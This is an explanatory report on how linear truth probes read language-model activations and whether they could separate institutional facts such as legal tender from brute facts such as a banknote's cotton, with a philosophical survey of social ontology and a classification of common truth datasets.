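# Whether Language Model Truth Representations Separate Institutional Facts from Brute Facts

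## Truth directions and the question asked of them

"This note contains cotton" and "this note is legal tender" can both be true of the same banknote. The first is true because of the fibres in the paper, and it would stay true even if everyone forgot what money was. The second is true only because a state has a rule to that effect and the relevant people accept it.

The philosopher John Searle called facts like the one about cotton brute facts and facts like the one about legal tender institutional facts. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives his formula, in which an institutional fact arises when one thing "counts as" another in some context.

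Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, process both sentences as text. Since 2022, researchers have shown that they can often tell whether a sentence is true from the numbers inside a model as it processes the sentence. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that compares these internal signs of truth for brute statements, like the one about cotton, and institutional statements, like the one about legal tender. The available evidence comes from related experiments, so its relevance depends on what they measure.

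### Activations and probes

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list at one layer and one position is an activation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) closely examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. They took the activation at the full stop. In this type of model, a position can draw only on the text up to that point, so the activation at the full stop can draw on the whole statement.

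To look for truth in a model's activations, researchers run hundreds of statements already labeled true or false through the model, store the activations, and fit a simple classifier, called a probe, that guesses the label from an activation. The model does not change. A linear probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, each activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the weights define a direction in that space, and the probe measures how far along that direction the point lies. If true and false statements separate along it, it is a truth direction.

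There are two common recipes for finding one. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, favour the difference of means:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ the average activation of the false ones. After subtracting the overall average from every activation, the score of a statement with activation x is θ · x (multiply matching entries, then add). The other recipe is the logistic probe:

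p(true) = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, and training searches for the weights w that give the known labels the highest probability.

The methods can disagree, as an invented example with two numbers per activation shows. Suppose truth moves an activation along (1, 0), while a nuisance variable such as sentence length moves it along (1, 1).

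| Statement | Label | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| B | true | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| C | false | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| D | false | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is θ = (2, 0). This is exactly the direction in which truth moves the activations, but length distorts the scores. B scores σ(−2) = 0.12 and is misclassified as false, while C is misclassified as true. The logistic fit gives the direction (1, −1), which cancels the effect of length and classifies all four statements correctly, but is not the direction in which truth moves the activations. Marks and Tegmark use this kind of case to argue for using the difference of means to find the truth direction. When the test statements come from the same source as the training statements,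 they add a correction for the spread of the data.

With real models, the choice of probe often has little effect on accuracy. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four types of probe and found that logistic probes were among the most accurate, difference-of-means probes were reasonably accurate, and all four types worked best in the middle layers.

### Scores and transfer

Probes are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. The table has four such pairs (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D). The difference of means ranks three of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75, and the logistic probe ranks all four correctly, for an AUROC of 1. Guessing gives 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but ranks the false ones higher.

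Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on where the cut-off between "true" and "false" is set. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested a classifier on sentences that a model had written. Its AUROC was 0.76, but its accuracy was 62% with the cut-off at 0.5 and 71% with the cut-off at about 0.87.

A probe's high accuracy on statements like those it was trained on can be very weak evidence about the language model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers only on the wording of statements, without a language model. They reached 97 to 99% accuracy on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", because the number words alone determine the answer. Similar accuracy from a probe on these comparisons is therefore almost no evidence about the model.

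Researchers therefore put weight on transfer, which is how well a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. When Garg trained the wording classifier on number comparisons and tested it on statements about what Spanish words mean, its accuracy fell to 49%, which is chance. Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 97% on the same transfer.

Testing transfer can also show that a probe has learned something other than truth. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and from the fourth layer on it separated true from false almost perfectly. When the sentences contained "not", its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it scored false sentences above true ones. It began to work on both kinds of sentence only in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest a plausible explanation for this sort of pattern, which is that the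 probe has found a direction for close association, on which Paris and France score high with or without a "not" between them.

### Reading a property and showing that the model uses it

Even a probe that transfers perfectly shows only that the information can be extracted from the model's activations, not that the model's later computation depends on it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

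Marks and Tegmark did so with LLaMA-2, an older family of Meta models. They gave the model two Spanish translations already marked TRUE or FALSE and a third for it to mark, and they added the truth direction to a few of the activations for that third statement. On their scale, 0 means that the answers did not move, and 1 means that the model marked false statements TRUE as confidently as it marks real truths. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction learned from sentences about cities scored 0.77. The logistic direction scored 0.13, although the two classify the translations about equally well. The table above shows how that can happen. Adding θ = (2, 0) to the false statement C lands exactly on the true statement A, and no multiple of (1, −1) ever will. (In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap nearly closed, at 0.58 against 0.55.)

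As a control, they also built a direction from text that was neither true nor false, sorted only by how probable its last word was. This direction scored 0.70 in the smaller model. They suggest this is because the true statements among the translations are nearly always the more probable ones as well. A direction can therefore change the model's answers without being a truth direction.

Other studies have also found differences between what probes can read from a model's activations and what the model uses. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a direction that classifies truth across many sorts of statement, yet pushing activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into component features and found that many of those a probe relied on had little effect on the model's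 behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in an image model that counts objects. Swapping activations in the middle layers changed the model's count, although probes could barely decode the count from them.

### How researchers found truth directions

Researchers were using probes before they became interested in how models represent truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing was most popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers were asking whether grammatical categories or sentence length could be extracted from a layer.

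Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned the method on truth, and did it without telling the probe which statements were true. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, once answered "Yes" (x⁺) and once "No" (x⁻), and subtracted the average activation of each group so that the words "Yes" and "No" would not give the game away. Then they searched for a direction whose probabilities p made this quantity small:

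[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term penalises a probe when the probabilities it assigns to an answer and its opposite don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the right-hand term penalises probabilities near 0.5.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. The method finds an axis but doesn't identify which end means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. They also noted that the method needs a model that is actively evaluating the truth of its input, and that nobody knew exactly when models do this.

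In April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell assembled about 6,000 labeled statements on six topics, then trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. It averaged 71% accuracy on one model and 83% on another. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it did not identify a direction. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that it failed on sentences containing "not".

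Marks and Tegmark wrote their paper partly in reply to that objection. They built short, uncontroversial statements from templates, added negated versions and sentences joined with "and" or "or", and mainly tested whether probes trained on one kind of statement worked on others. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that the probes detect something general, though later work disputes how far it extends and whether a single direction can capture it.

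Marks and Tegmark noted that they could not distinguish truth from "commonly believed" because their statements were uncontroversial. This limit matters for the banknote. Everyone might be wrong about whether it is made of cotton, but a suitable kind of acceptance is part of what makes it legal tender.

### Three senses of "separate"

Whether truth representations separate institutional facts from brute facts can mean three different things:

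1. Does one truth direction classify both kinds of fact?
2. Can the kind of fact itself be read from activations?
3. Does the truth reading change when acceptance changes?

To test whether statements of brute and institutional fact share a truth direction, researchers can train a probe on statements like the one about cotton, measure its AUROC on statements like the one about legal tender, and then swap the two sets. High scores both ways would mean that the two kinds share a direction. Low scores are harder to interpret, because Ying and colleagues found pairs of domains where transfer failed badly but a probe trained on all the domains together still did well. A failed transfer may therefore only mean that the probe missed the shared direction.

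A probe for the kind of fact has to sort statements into "institutional" and "brute" rather than true and false, with true and false statements equally common in both groups. Statements about institutions are full of words like "legal", "president" and "owns", so a classifier with no access to a language model could sort them by vocabulary alone. The probe would have to beat at least Garg's wording baseline.

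Researchers can address the question about acceptance with an "acceptance test", in which they change what people accept in the context, leave the statement as it is, and check whether the truth reading changes.

A model could pass tests for a shared truth direction and for the kind of fact, but fail a test for acceptance. In an invented example, a country has a ten-crown note and a model has two numbers per activation. "The note contains cotton" sits at (3, −2) and the false "the note contains silk" at (−3, −2). "The note is legal tender" sits at (3, 2) and the false "the note is a passport" at (−3, 2). A truth direction fitted to the statements about fibres is (6, 0), and it also ranks the legal tender statement above the passport one. A direction for the kind of fact is (0, 4), and it perfectly separates the institutional statements from the brute ones.

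If a preceding sentence says that parliament has withdrawn the ten-crown note and that banks, shops and courts no longer accept it, "The note is legal tender" becomes false. In this model, the statement's activation stays at (3, 2), and the truth probe still returns "true". The first number is high because the training text paired the note with "legal tender" thousands of times, and legal vocabulary raised the second. Neither number depends on what the people in the story accept. In a model that passed the test, the statement's activation would move to near (−3, 2), while the activation of the statement about cotton would stay the same.

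The claim about cotton needs a separate test, in which the added sentence says that everyone in the country has become convinced that the notes are pure linen. The reading for "the note contains cotton" should not move, because people's beliefs do not change what the notes are made of. Without this control, a model whose truth reading simply followed the latest sentence would pass the acceptance test for the wrong reason. Because the test changes the text and not the activations, a pass would show what the truth reading responds to, but not whether the model uses it causally.

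The opposite combination is also possible. A model might have one direction for truths about money and office and another for truths about materials. A probe trained on statements about cotton would then do no better than chance on statements about legal tender. But a reading along the legal-tender direction could still flip when the law in the story changed.

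## What makes a fact institutional

An acceptance test needs statements whose truth depends on acceptance and control statements whose truth does not. The banknote provides an easy pair. Other facts are harder to sort, and philosophers disagree even about why one statement in the banknote pair depends on acceptance and the other does not.

### Brute facts

The word "brute" came into this debate through Anscombe's *On Brute Facts* (1958), a paper about a debt to a grocer. A customer orders potatoes, and the grocer delivers them and sends a bill. Anscombe argued that the customer's debt consists in nothing more than these events, although they amount to a debt only where people have institutions such as buying and selling. She called the order, the delivery and the bill brute relative to the debt. Similarly, carting potatoes to the house and leaving them there is brute relative to supplying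 them, and the debt is brute relative to the customer's being solvent. In this usage, a fact is brute only in comparison with some other description.

The brute facts do not guarantee the debt. If the order and delivery were part of an amateur film, the customer would owe nothing, even if he ate the potatoes. Anscombe thought that nobody could list all such exceptions in advance, because one can always imagine a further context that changes whether he owes the money. She also pointed out that "I owe the grocer" presupposes institutions without describing them. Likewise, "this note is legal tender" presupposes institutions but does not mention parliaments, courts or acceptance. A language model could therefore learn to sort many such sentences into true and false without learning what makes them true.

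Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, made the contrast absolute by defining a brute fact as one that needs no human institution to exist. Examples are that there is snow near the summit of Mount Everest and that a hydrogen atom has one electron. People need language, and sometimes other conventions, to state such facts. The statement "The sun is ninety-three million miles from the earth" relies on the mile, but the distance would be the same if nobody had ever measured it.

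Metaphysicians also use "brute fact" for a fact that has no explanation, as Bertrand Russell did in effect when he said that the universe is just there. A brute fact in Searle's sense can have an explanation. A coin's mass, for example, is brute even though the coin's size and metal explain it.

### Rules that create a status

Searle distinguishes regulative rules from constitutive ones. "Drive on the right" is regulative because people could drive before anyone made the rule. The rules of chess are constitutive because without them people could push bits of wood around a board, but there would be no checkmate and no game to win. Searle holds that institutional facts exist only within systems of constitutive rules, which typically take the form "X counts as Y in context C". In the United States (C), for example, a bill that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing has issued (X) counts as money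 (Y).

In a sentence with "counts as", replacing a term with another term for the same thing can make a true sentence false. Bills issued by the Bureau count as money in the United States. If money is the root of all evil, it does not follow that these bills *count as* the root of all evil in the United States, even though "money" and "the root of all evil" would then refer to the same thing. Searle takes this as a clue that institutional facts have a mental component, since it matters which description people apply to the object.

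An institution requires more than human purposes. A piece of metal is a screwdriver only because people made it or use it as one, but it turns screws because of its shape. A banknote's shape and fibres are not enough to make it function as money. *What is Money?* (Smit, Buekens and du Plessis) illustrates the difference with Searle's example of a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. At first the wall physically keeps strangers out. Over the years it wears down to a line of stones, which can still keep strangers out, but only if the neighbours recognise it as a boundary. Marking the boundary has become a "status function", a function that a thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status.

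The acceptance has to be collective, which requires more than each person separately accepting the same thing. Two violinists who practise in adjoining rooms and happen to keep time are not playing together in the way that two violinists in an orchestra are. Searle attributes the difference to an attitude of the form "we intend" in each orchestra player's head, and he denies that this attitude reduces to individual intentions plus beliefs about other people's beliefs. Other philosophers argue that it does, usually with the help of common knowledge.

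The formula "X counts as Y" does not fit companies well. Founders create a corporation by filing papers, but no building, document or group of people becomes the corporation. Most money is similar, because it exists as bank balances, which are records with no corresponding coins. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, a short statement of his later theory, Searle accepts both cases and adds that a group may come to treat someone as its boss without any prior rule about bosses. His revised claim is that people create institutional facts by representing them as already holding, as the chair of a meeting does by saying "the meeting is adjourned". He calls such a representation a Status Function Declaration.

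One of Searle's examples is the sentence printed on American banknotes, "This note is legal tender for all debts public and private". The officials responsible for the sentence make it true by declaring it, while a tourist who says the same thing about the note only reports a fact that already holds. The same words can therefore create an institutional fact or describe one.

According to Searle, every status function also creates what he calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties and permissions. These give people reasons to act whether or not they feel like it. If Searle has promised to give a lecture, for example, he has a reason to get out of bed that morning even if he would rather stay there.

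### Objective to know, dependent on minds

A piece of paper is money only because people believe that it is, but Searle argues that its being money can still be an objective fact, because "objective" has two meanings. A judgment is objective to know if its truth doesn't depend on the attitudes of the people making or hearing it. "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during the year 1632" meets this standard, but "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens" does not. A thing is objective in its existence if it would exist without anyone to perceive or think about it, as a mountain would and a pain would not. A judgment can be objective in the first sense even if it is about something that isn't objective in the second. For example, "I now have a pain in my lower back" is objectively true or false, although the pain exists only in a mind. Searle argues that the same holds for judgments about money, which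 also depends on minds for its existence.

One person's opinion therefore can't change most institutional facts. Thomasson's *Social Entities* gives the example of Sam, whose driving licence stays suspended even though he refuses to believe that the authorities have suspended it.

Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, doubts that Searle can hold both that the existence of social things is subjective and that facts about them are objective. Sherlock Holmes depends on minds for his existence, and that is why it is not an objective fact about the world that he lived in Baker Street. Khalidi would rather stop calling social things "subjective". Tigers depend on life and nobody thinks them less real for it, so he sees no reason to think money less real because it depends on minds. Khalidi and Searle disagree about how to describe money's existence, but neither gives a reason to think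 that "this note is legal tender" is less fit for a label of "true" or "false" than "this note contains cotton".

### Whose acceptance, and of what

The idea that something is money because people think it is could apply to money in general or to each note separately. Khalidi recounts Searle's example of a ten-dollar bill that falls straight from the printing press into a crack in the floorboards. It is still a ten-dollar bill, even though nobody ever thinks about it.

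Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, turns this into a definition. For any concrete thing x and any institutional kind K, x is K if and only if there is a set of conditions C such that

(a) the community accepts that anything meeting C is K, and

(b) x meets C.

For the lost bill, acceptance matters only at (a), because whether the bill meets C depends on who printed it. In other cases acceptance matters twice. For example, a person becomes president only if they take the oath and others regard them as president, so C itself includes an attitude towards that person.

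Under this definition, a community cannot be wrong about the conditions it accepts as sufficient for belonging to a kind. Suppose that a society accepts that cowry shells of a certain type are money. Any shell of that type then satisfies both (a) and (b), so it is money, and the accepted rule is true. Thomasson limits this guarantee to conditions that people accept as sufficient, so they may still be mistaken about merely necessary ones. The guarantee also applies only to the community whose acceptance sustains the kind, so a foreigner can be entirely wrong about it.

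In *Social Entities*, Thomasson distinguishes rules about one particular thing (this river is our boundary) from general rules (any banknote with this pattern and origin is worth twenty dollars). She adds a third kind, rules that bring a new thing into existence, to account for laws and companies. For example, if Congress passes a bill and the president signs it, there is a new law, which still exists if the signed paper is destroyed.

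The group whose attitudes sustain an institutional fact is often smaller than the whole community. Khalidi observes that whether someone is a permanent resident of a country depends on state officials applying its statutes, and that the attitudes of society at large do not settle it. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of this division of labour in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that every legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", the standard its officials use to identify valid law. That rule exists because judges and other officials accept and use it. Ordinary citizens need only obey most of the laws it identifies, and many could not state the rule itself.

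Brian Epstein's *Social Ontology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates theories of what social things consist of from theories of how people set up social categories. Epstein uses "grounds" for the facts that make a particular note legal tender, such as its having come from the right press. He uses "anchors" for the facts that put in place the rule for what counts as legal tender, such as the attitudes of officials. Thomasson's definition includes both, but Epstein thinks it important to keep them apart.

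The distinction affects how to design an acceptance test. If a story says that parliament has withdrawn the ten-crown note, a reader can infer that the note is no longer legal tender from the rule that parliament decides such things. Nobody in the story has stopped accepting that rule. A model could pass this test by having learned that withdrawn notes aren't legal tender, much as it might have learned that melted ice isn't solid. A stricter test would use a story in which the statutes stay the same but judges, banks and tax offices stop recognising parliament's authority over money.

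### What a whole community can be wrong about

Khalidi sorts social kinds by whether people must have attitudes towards the kind for it to exist, and whether they must also have attitudes towards each instance.

| Khalidi's examples | Attitudes towards the kind? | Attitudes towards each instance? |
|---|---|---|
| recession, racism | not needed | not needed |
| money, war | needed | not needed |
| permanent resident, prime minister | needed | needed |

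If something can belong to an institutional kind without anyone having attitudes towards that particular thing, everyone can be wrong about whether it belongs. For example, everyone who handles an undetected forged note may believe it is genuine. By Thomasson's definition it is still not legal tender, because the accepted condition is that the authorised press printed it. Thomasson also describes the opposite error, in which people fail to recognise a real instance. If a society accepts that whoever pulls the sword from the stone is its king, and a foreigner pulls it out unseen and leaves, he is king even though nobody in that society knows it.

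For a marriage to take place, the couple, the official and the witnesses must all accept that it is taking place, but their acceptance is rarely enough. In many legal systems, a marriage is void if either party is already married. Suppose the groom's earlier divorce never took effect because of a defect in the paperwork that nobody notices. The new marriage is then void, even if everyone at the wedding is sincere and the couple live together for forty years.

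Permanent residence often works the other way. Khalidi notes that if officials overlook an applicant's criminal record and grant the status anyway, their decision usually settles whether the applicant has it. The law may make either the underlying facts or an official's finding about them decisive. Even a final decision can be wrong. Hart compared courts to the scorer in a game, whose ruling stands even if the players can tell from their shared rule that it was a mistake.

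Hart also argued, in a paper that Thomasson discusses, that no simple list of conditions defines a legal concept like contract. A signed agreement may fail because someone signed under duress, and courts also look to precedent. Thomasson solves this by making the accepted condition hypothetical. Something is a contract if it *would* count as one in a judgment that followed the rules, whether or not a court has ever looked at it. This also gives the right answer for the couple with the defective divorce.

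Thomasson argues that an economy can be in recession even if nobody in the society has the concept of a recession. Wages, loans and sales all depend on accepted rules, but none of those rules is about recessions. She treats recessions as by-products of institutional facts, along with patterns such as unintended bias against women in hiring and pay. Burman (2018) counts such cases as one of three central objections to Searle's analysis.

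According to Khalidi, Searle conceded in *Making the Social World* (2010) that recessions do not depend on attitudes towards recessions, but called them "systematic fallouts" of facts that do depend on such attitudes. Searle did not say whether the fallout is causal or conceptual. Historians face a version of the same problem. *Kinds Before Their Concepts* (2026) discusses how they can explain how a social kind emerged before anyone recognised it, with race as the main case.

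A border drawn along a river is close to the opposite extreme. Thomasson points out that if two countries accept a particular river as their boundary, they cannot be unaware of that fact, because their acceptance makes it true. They can still be wrong about what follows from it. If their treaty says the boundary moves with the main channel, and the channel has shifted since the last survey, a village that everyone believes is in one country may be in the other.

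There is less agreement about war. Khalidi quotes Searle's fantasy of a Paris cocktail party that gets out of hand and causes more casualties than the Battle of Austerlitz. Searle insists that this is still not a war, because something is a war only if people think it is one. Khalidi replies that a border skirmish might escalate until historians, looking at troop numbers, casualties and duration, could rightly call it a war, even if nobody did so at the time. He adds that the guests in Paris could all be mistaken in calling their brawl a cocktail party. His reply is persuasive for war, because whether something is a war depends partly on what armies do to each other. It would not work for "prime minister", since nobody becomes prime minister just by behaving like one.

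People can also be wrong about what their institutions depend on. Thomasson notes that subjects may believe God appointed their king, when he is king only because they accept him as king. Their chronicles would then record accurately who was king but give the wrong reason. A language model trained on such texts would have good evidence about who was king but poor evidence that his being king depended on acceptance.

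### Money without status functions

A rival tradition tries to explain institutions through what individuals want and expect. David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), analysed conventions as solutions to coordination problems. For example, each driver keeps to the right because the others do, and would keep to the left if the others did. Lewis added conditions about what people believe about each other's beliefs. Francesco Guala's *Understanding Institutions* (2016) combines this account with the idea of a rule, defining an institution as a set of "rules in equilibrium", which people have reason to follow as long as others do. A law that gives nobody such a reason has no effect in practice, even if a parliament passed it.

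Smit and colleagues make the same kind of argument about Searle's favourite example. They replace "X counts as Y in C" with "S has an incentive to act in manner Z towards X", where S is a person and X is an object. A traffic light is an object at which drivers have an incentive to stop on red, and Smit and colleagues think a status would explain nothing further. A border can arise on a desert island when Alex and Bob each threaten to beat up the other for crossing a line. Neither has to think in terms of "we", and each can understand the whole situation using ideas like "line" and "getting beaten up".

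Smit and colleagues' account of money begins with barter on an island where nobody smokes. Alex, who used to ask for a chicken in exchange for three shirts, announces that he will now take 20 cigarettes instead. If Bob and Carol believe him, cigarettes become worth having because they can buy shirts. Bob and Carol then have reason to accept cigarettes from each other too, which gives Alex a further reason to keep accepting them. Once enough people join in, cigarettes are money, without anyone having collectively assigned them a function. Smit and colleagues say that the source of the incentive makes no difference, since Alex could have obtained the same result by demanding a monthly tribute in cigarettes.

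This explains well how money starts and why it lasts. Guala, quoted by Khalidi, argues that what counts as money depends on the causal properties of the things used as money as well as on acceptance. For example, ice would make poor money in a warm country. Searle allows for such constraints but regards them as minimal.

Obligation is harder to explain through incentives. Tieffenbach (2010), in *Searle and Menger on Money*, treats the economist Carl Menger's account of money, which also starts from individuals, as a counterexample to Searle's claim that all institutional facts need collective acceptance. But she argues that Menger's assumption of self-interest leaves out the rights and duties that institutions involve. Anscombe's customer still owes the grocer after losing everything and going to prison with no prospect of payment. Smit and colleagues can weaken the objection because they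 count moral beliefs as incentives.

A forged note seems harder for incentive-based accounts to explain. People have the same incentive to accept an undetected forgery as a genuine note. A defender could reply that people would refuse the forgery if they knew where it came from, but this reply relies on a condition about the note's origin, which the accepted rule already supplied. The rule-based account therefore explains facts about legal validity better, while incentives explain more about money in everyday use.

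Money and legal tender can differ in practice. Cigarettes served as money in prisoner-of-war camps, as Smit and colleagues mention, but they were never legal tender. A state can also support a failing currency. In Zimbabwe in 2009, with inflation in the millions, the government paid its soldiers in Zimbabwean dollars, took taxes in them and made it illegal to refuse them. "This is money" and "this is legal tender" can thus depend on different people doing different things, so a careful experimenter would treat them as separate statements.

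### A working definition and its unclear cases

From here on, a fact is institutional if it holds only because the relevant people accept a rule or a status for that kind of thing. Without their acceptance, the fact would not hold, even if the physical object were unchanged. The relevant people may be the public, as with a custom, or officials, as with most law. To accept a status is to treat something as having it, in thought or in practice, which doesn't require approval. A republican who thinks the monarchy absurd can still accept that the king is king. The definition is neutral on whether acceptance ultimately reduces to incentives. As in Searle's usage, a fact is brute if it can hold without any human institution.

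Some facts are neither institutional nor brute. Recessions are not brute because they depend on institutions, but no accepted rule about recessions creates them. They would disappear if people stopped accepting money and wages, but not if people merely stopped believing in recessions. Other facts count as brute on this definition but would make poor controls in an acceptance test, because they can change when people's attitudes change. Whether a piece of metal is a screwdriver depends on what its makers and users intend, though not on a rule that a community accepts. "Most people in the country think that the notes are linen" is a fact about attitudes and does not involve a status.

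Facts about language are easy to misclassify. The Spanish word "gato" means "cat" by convention among speakers, so that fact counts as institutional here. A particular cat's weight of four kilograms is a brute fact, even though the sentence stating it uses conventional words and a conventional unit.

Whether a fact is institutional is also separate from whether it can change. Who is president changes, but so does the height of a tree, which is a brute fact. Some institutional facts are in the past. Cowry shells were once money, and as Thomasson notes, that remains true after everyone has stopped accepting them. Such a fact depends on acceptance at the time the statement is about, so an acceptance test on a past-tense sentence would have to change what people accepted then. There are exceptions, because officials sometimes act retroactively. In 2012 cycling's governing body stripped Lance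 Armstrong of his seven Tour de France titles, so "Armstrong won the 1999 Tour" stopped matching the official record 13 years after the race.

Other cases have no sharp answer, such as how many deaths turn a skirmish into a war. *Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) attributes philosophers' neglect of such questions to the widespread assumption that collective attitudes determine what belongs to a social kind, which would mean the community could not be wrong about it. The relevant authorities can also disagree, as when some governments recognise a territory as a state and others do not. The definition then gives no single answer until someone specifies whose acceptance counts.

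## Which kinds of fact the standard truth datasets contain

Researchers train truth probes on lists of statements labeled true or false, and no published list appears to label its statements as institutional or brute. Some lists use other categories. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception detection, groups statements largely by logical form. One form, "X is a type of Y", fits both a brute fact such as "a whale is a type of mammal" and an institutional fact such as "a cheque is a type of payment".

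Ying and colleagues' dataset, FLEED, comes closer to sorting statements by what makes them true. Its name stands for its five types: fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional. None of these is the same as "institutional", though some are easy to confuse with it.

### Five kinds of truth that resemble institutional facts

Anyone who understands the word "triangle" can work out that a triangle has three sides, so that fact is definitional. "A capital is a country's seat of government" is also definitional, and it would hold even if every country had dissolved. "Paris is the capital of France" is institutional but not definitional, because it depends on which city the French state accepts as its capital, and understanding the word "capital" is not enough to work that out. The logical positivists of the 1930s thought that definitional truths also rest on convention, but even on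 their view, the definition of "capital" holds without anyone accepting a particular city as one.

Facts about what words mean are only one kind of institutional fact. If English speakers started using the phrase "legal tender" for cowry shells, creditors would still not have to accept shells, because the law would be the same as before. And when a parliament withdraws a banknote, the note stops being legal tender even though the meaning of the phrase hasn't changed.

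"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", one of FLEED's fictional truths, depends on what Tolkien wrote. It would still be true in the novel if every reader misremembered the plot. Stories also contain institutions. Aragorn becomes king of Gondor without the acceptance from real people that a real king needs, and his kingship places no obligations on them.

Ethical claims differ from institutional facts wherever the law is unjust. In 1850, Virginia law treated enslaved people as property, so "this man is legally that man's property" could be true while "there is nothing wrong with owning him" was false. Some philosophers think moral truths also depend on what a society accepts, which would make them more like institutional facts. FLEED's ethical labels follow what people generally recognise as ethical, so they record acceptance whether or not acceptance makes an action right.

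A mutable fact (one whose correct answer changes over time) can be brute, like the height of a tree. Institutional facts can also be permanent. For example, Lviv was in Austria-Hungary in 1900, and later border changes do not affect that.

### Sorting the statements

Three collections cover most of the relevant statements. The first, Marks and Tegmark's, contains eight sets they built from templates and three they adapted from other researchers.

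One of the adapted sets comes from CounterFact, the second collection. Meng, Bau and colleagues built it for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test whether they could change single facts inside a model, such as moving Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. Each record links a subject to an object through a relation, and the false version substitutes another object that occurs with the same relation. The relations come from ParaRel, a resource of 38 relations introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). The table covers the eight relations with the most usable pairs in CounterFact, as listed in Vicidomini's *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026).

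FLEED is the third collection. It has about 1,200 statements of each type, except for the ethical type, which has 4,000.

The table's classification is original to this report and based on the templates and sample statements in the papers, so individual statements may belong in other categories. "Abstract" marks truths of mathematics, logic and definition. These are brute under the working definition because they hold without any human institution, but they are not about physical things.

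| Statements | Example or form | Kind | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Zagreb is in Japan (false) | Institutional | Cities in disputed territory |
| Spanish translation | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor" (false) | Institutional | No authority settles most word meanings |
| Number comparisons | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four (true) | Brute, abstract | Some philosophers think people construct mathematics |
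| Companies | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg (true) | Institutional | A company's line of business, which depends on what it does |
| Common claims | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable (true) | Mixed | Tomatoes: botanists call them fruit, but US customs law has treated them as vegetables |
| CounterFact: citizenship | X is a citizen of Y | Institutional | People from states that no longer exist |
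| CounterFact: official language | The official language of X is Y | Institutional | Countries with several official languages |
| CounterFact: sport position | X plays as Y | Institutional | The rules of football mention goalkeepers but not midfielders |
| CounterFact: manufacturer | Audi produces the Audi R8 (true) | Mixed | Building a car is a physical process, but the builder is a company |
| CounterFact: country of origin | X comes from Y | Mixed | Films and products made in several countries |
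| CounterFact: mother tongue, languages spoken | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish (true) | Neither | Where one language ends and the next begins |
| CounterFact: continent | X is in Y | Mostly brute | The line between Europe and Asia is a convention |
| FLEED: definitional | A triangle has three sides (true) | Brute, abstract | "Water is a chemical compound with the formula H₂O", which chemists had to discover |
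| FLEED: logical | 99 < 100 (true) | Brute, abstract | The same doubt as for number comparisons |
| FLEED: empirical | Paris is the capital of France (true) | Mixed | See below |
| FLEED: fictional | Peter Pan can fly (true) | Neither | "Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers", an institutional fact inside a story |
| FLEED: ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" (not wrong) | Neither | Duties that exist only because of an institution, such as a jury |

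"Neither" covers several kinds of case. A person's mother tongue depends on the existence of a language, which is conventional, but someone can be a native speaker without anyone accepting them as one, just as an economy can be in recession without anyone accepting that it is.

The eight datasets that Marks and Tegmark built contain 10,660 statements. Of these, 5,992 are about which country a city is in (including negated statements and pairs joined by "and" or "or"), and 708 are about Spanish words. Both groups are institutional on this classification, and together they make up 63% of the statements. The other 3,960 compare numbers. None of the 10,660 is a brute statement about a physical thing, such as "this note contains cotton".

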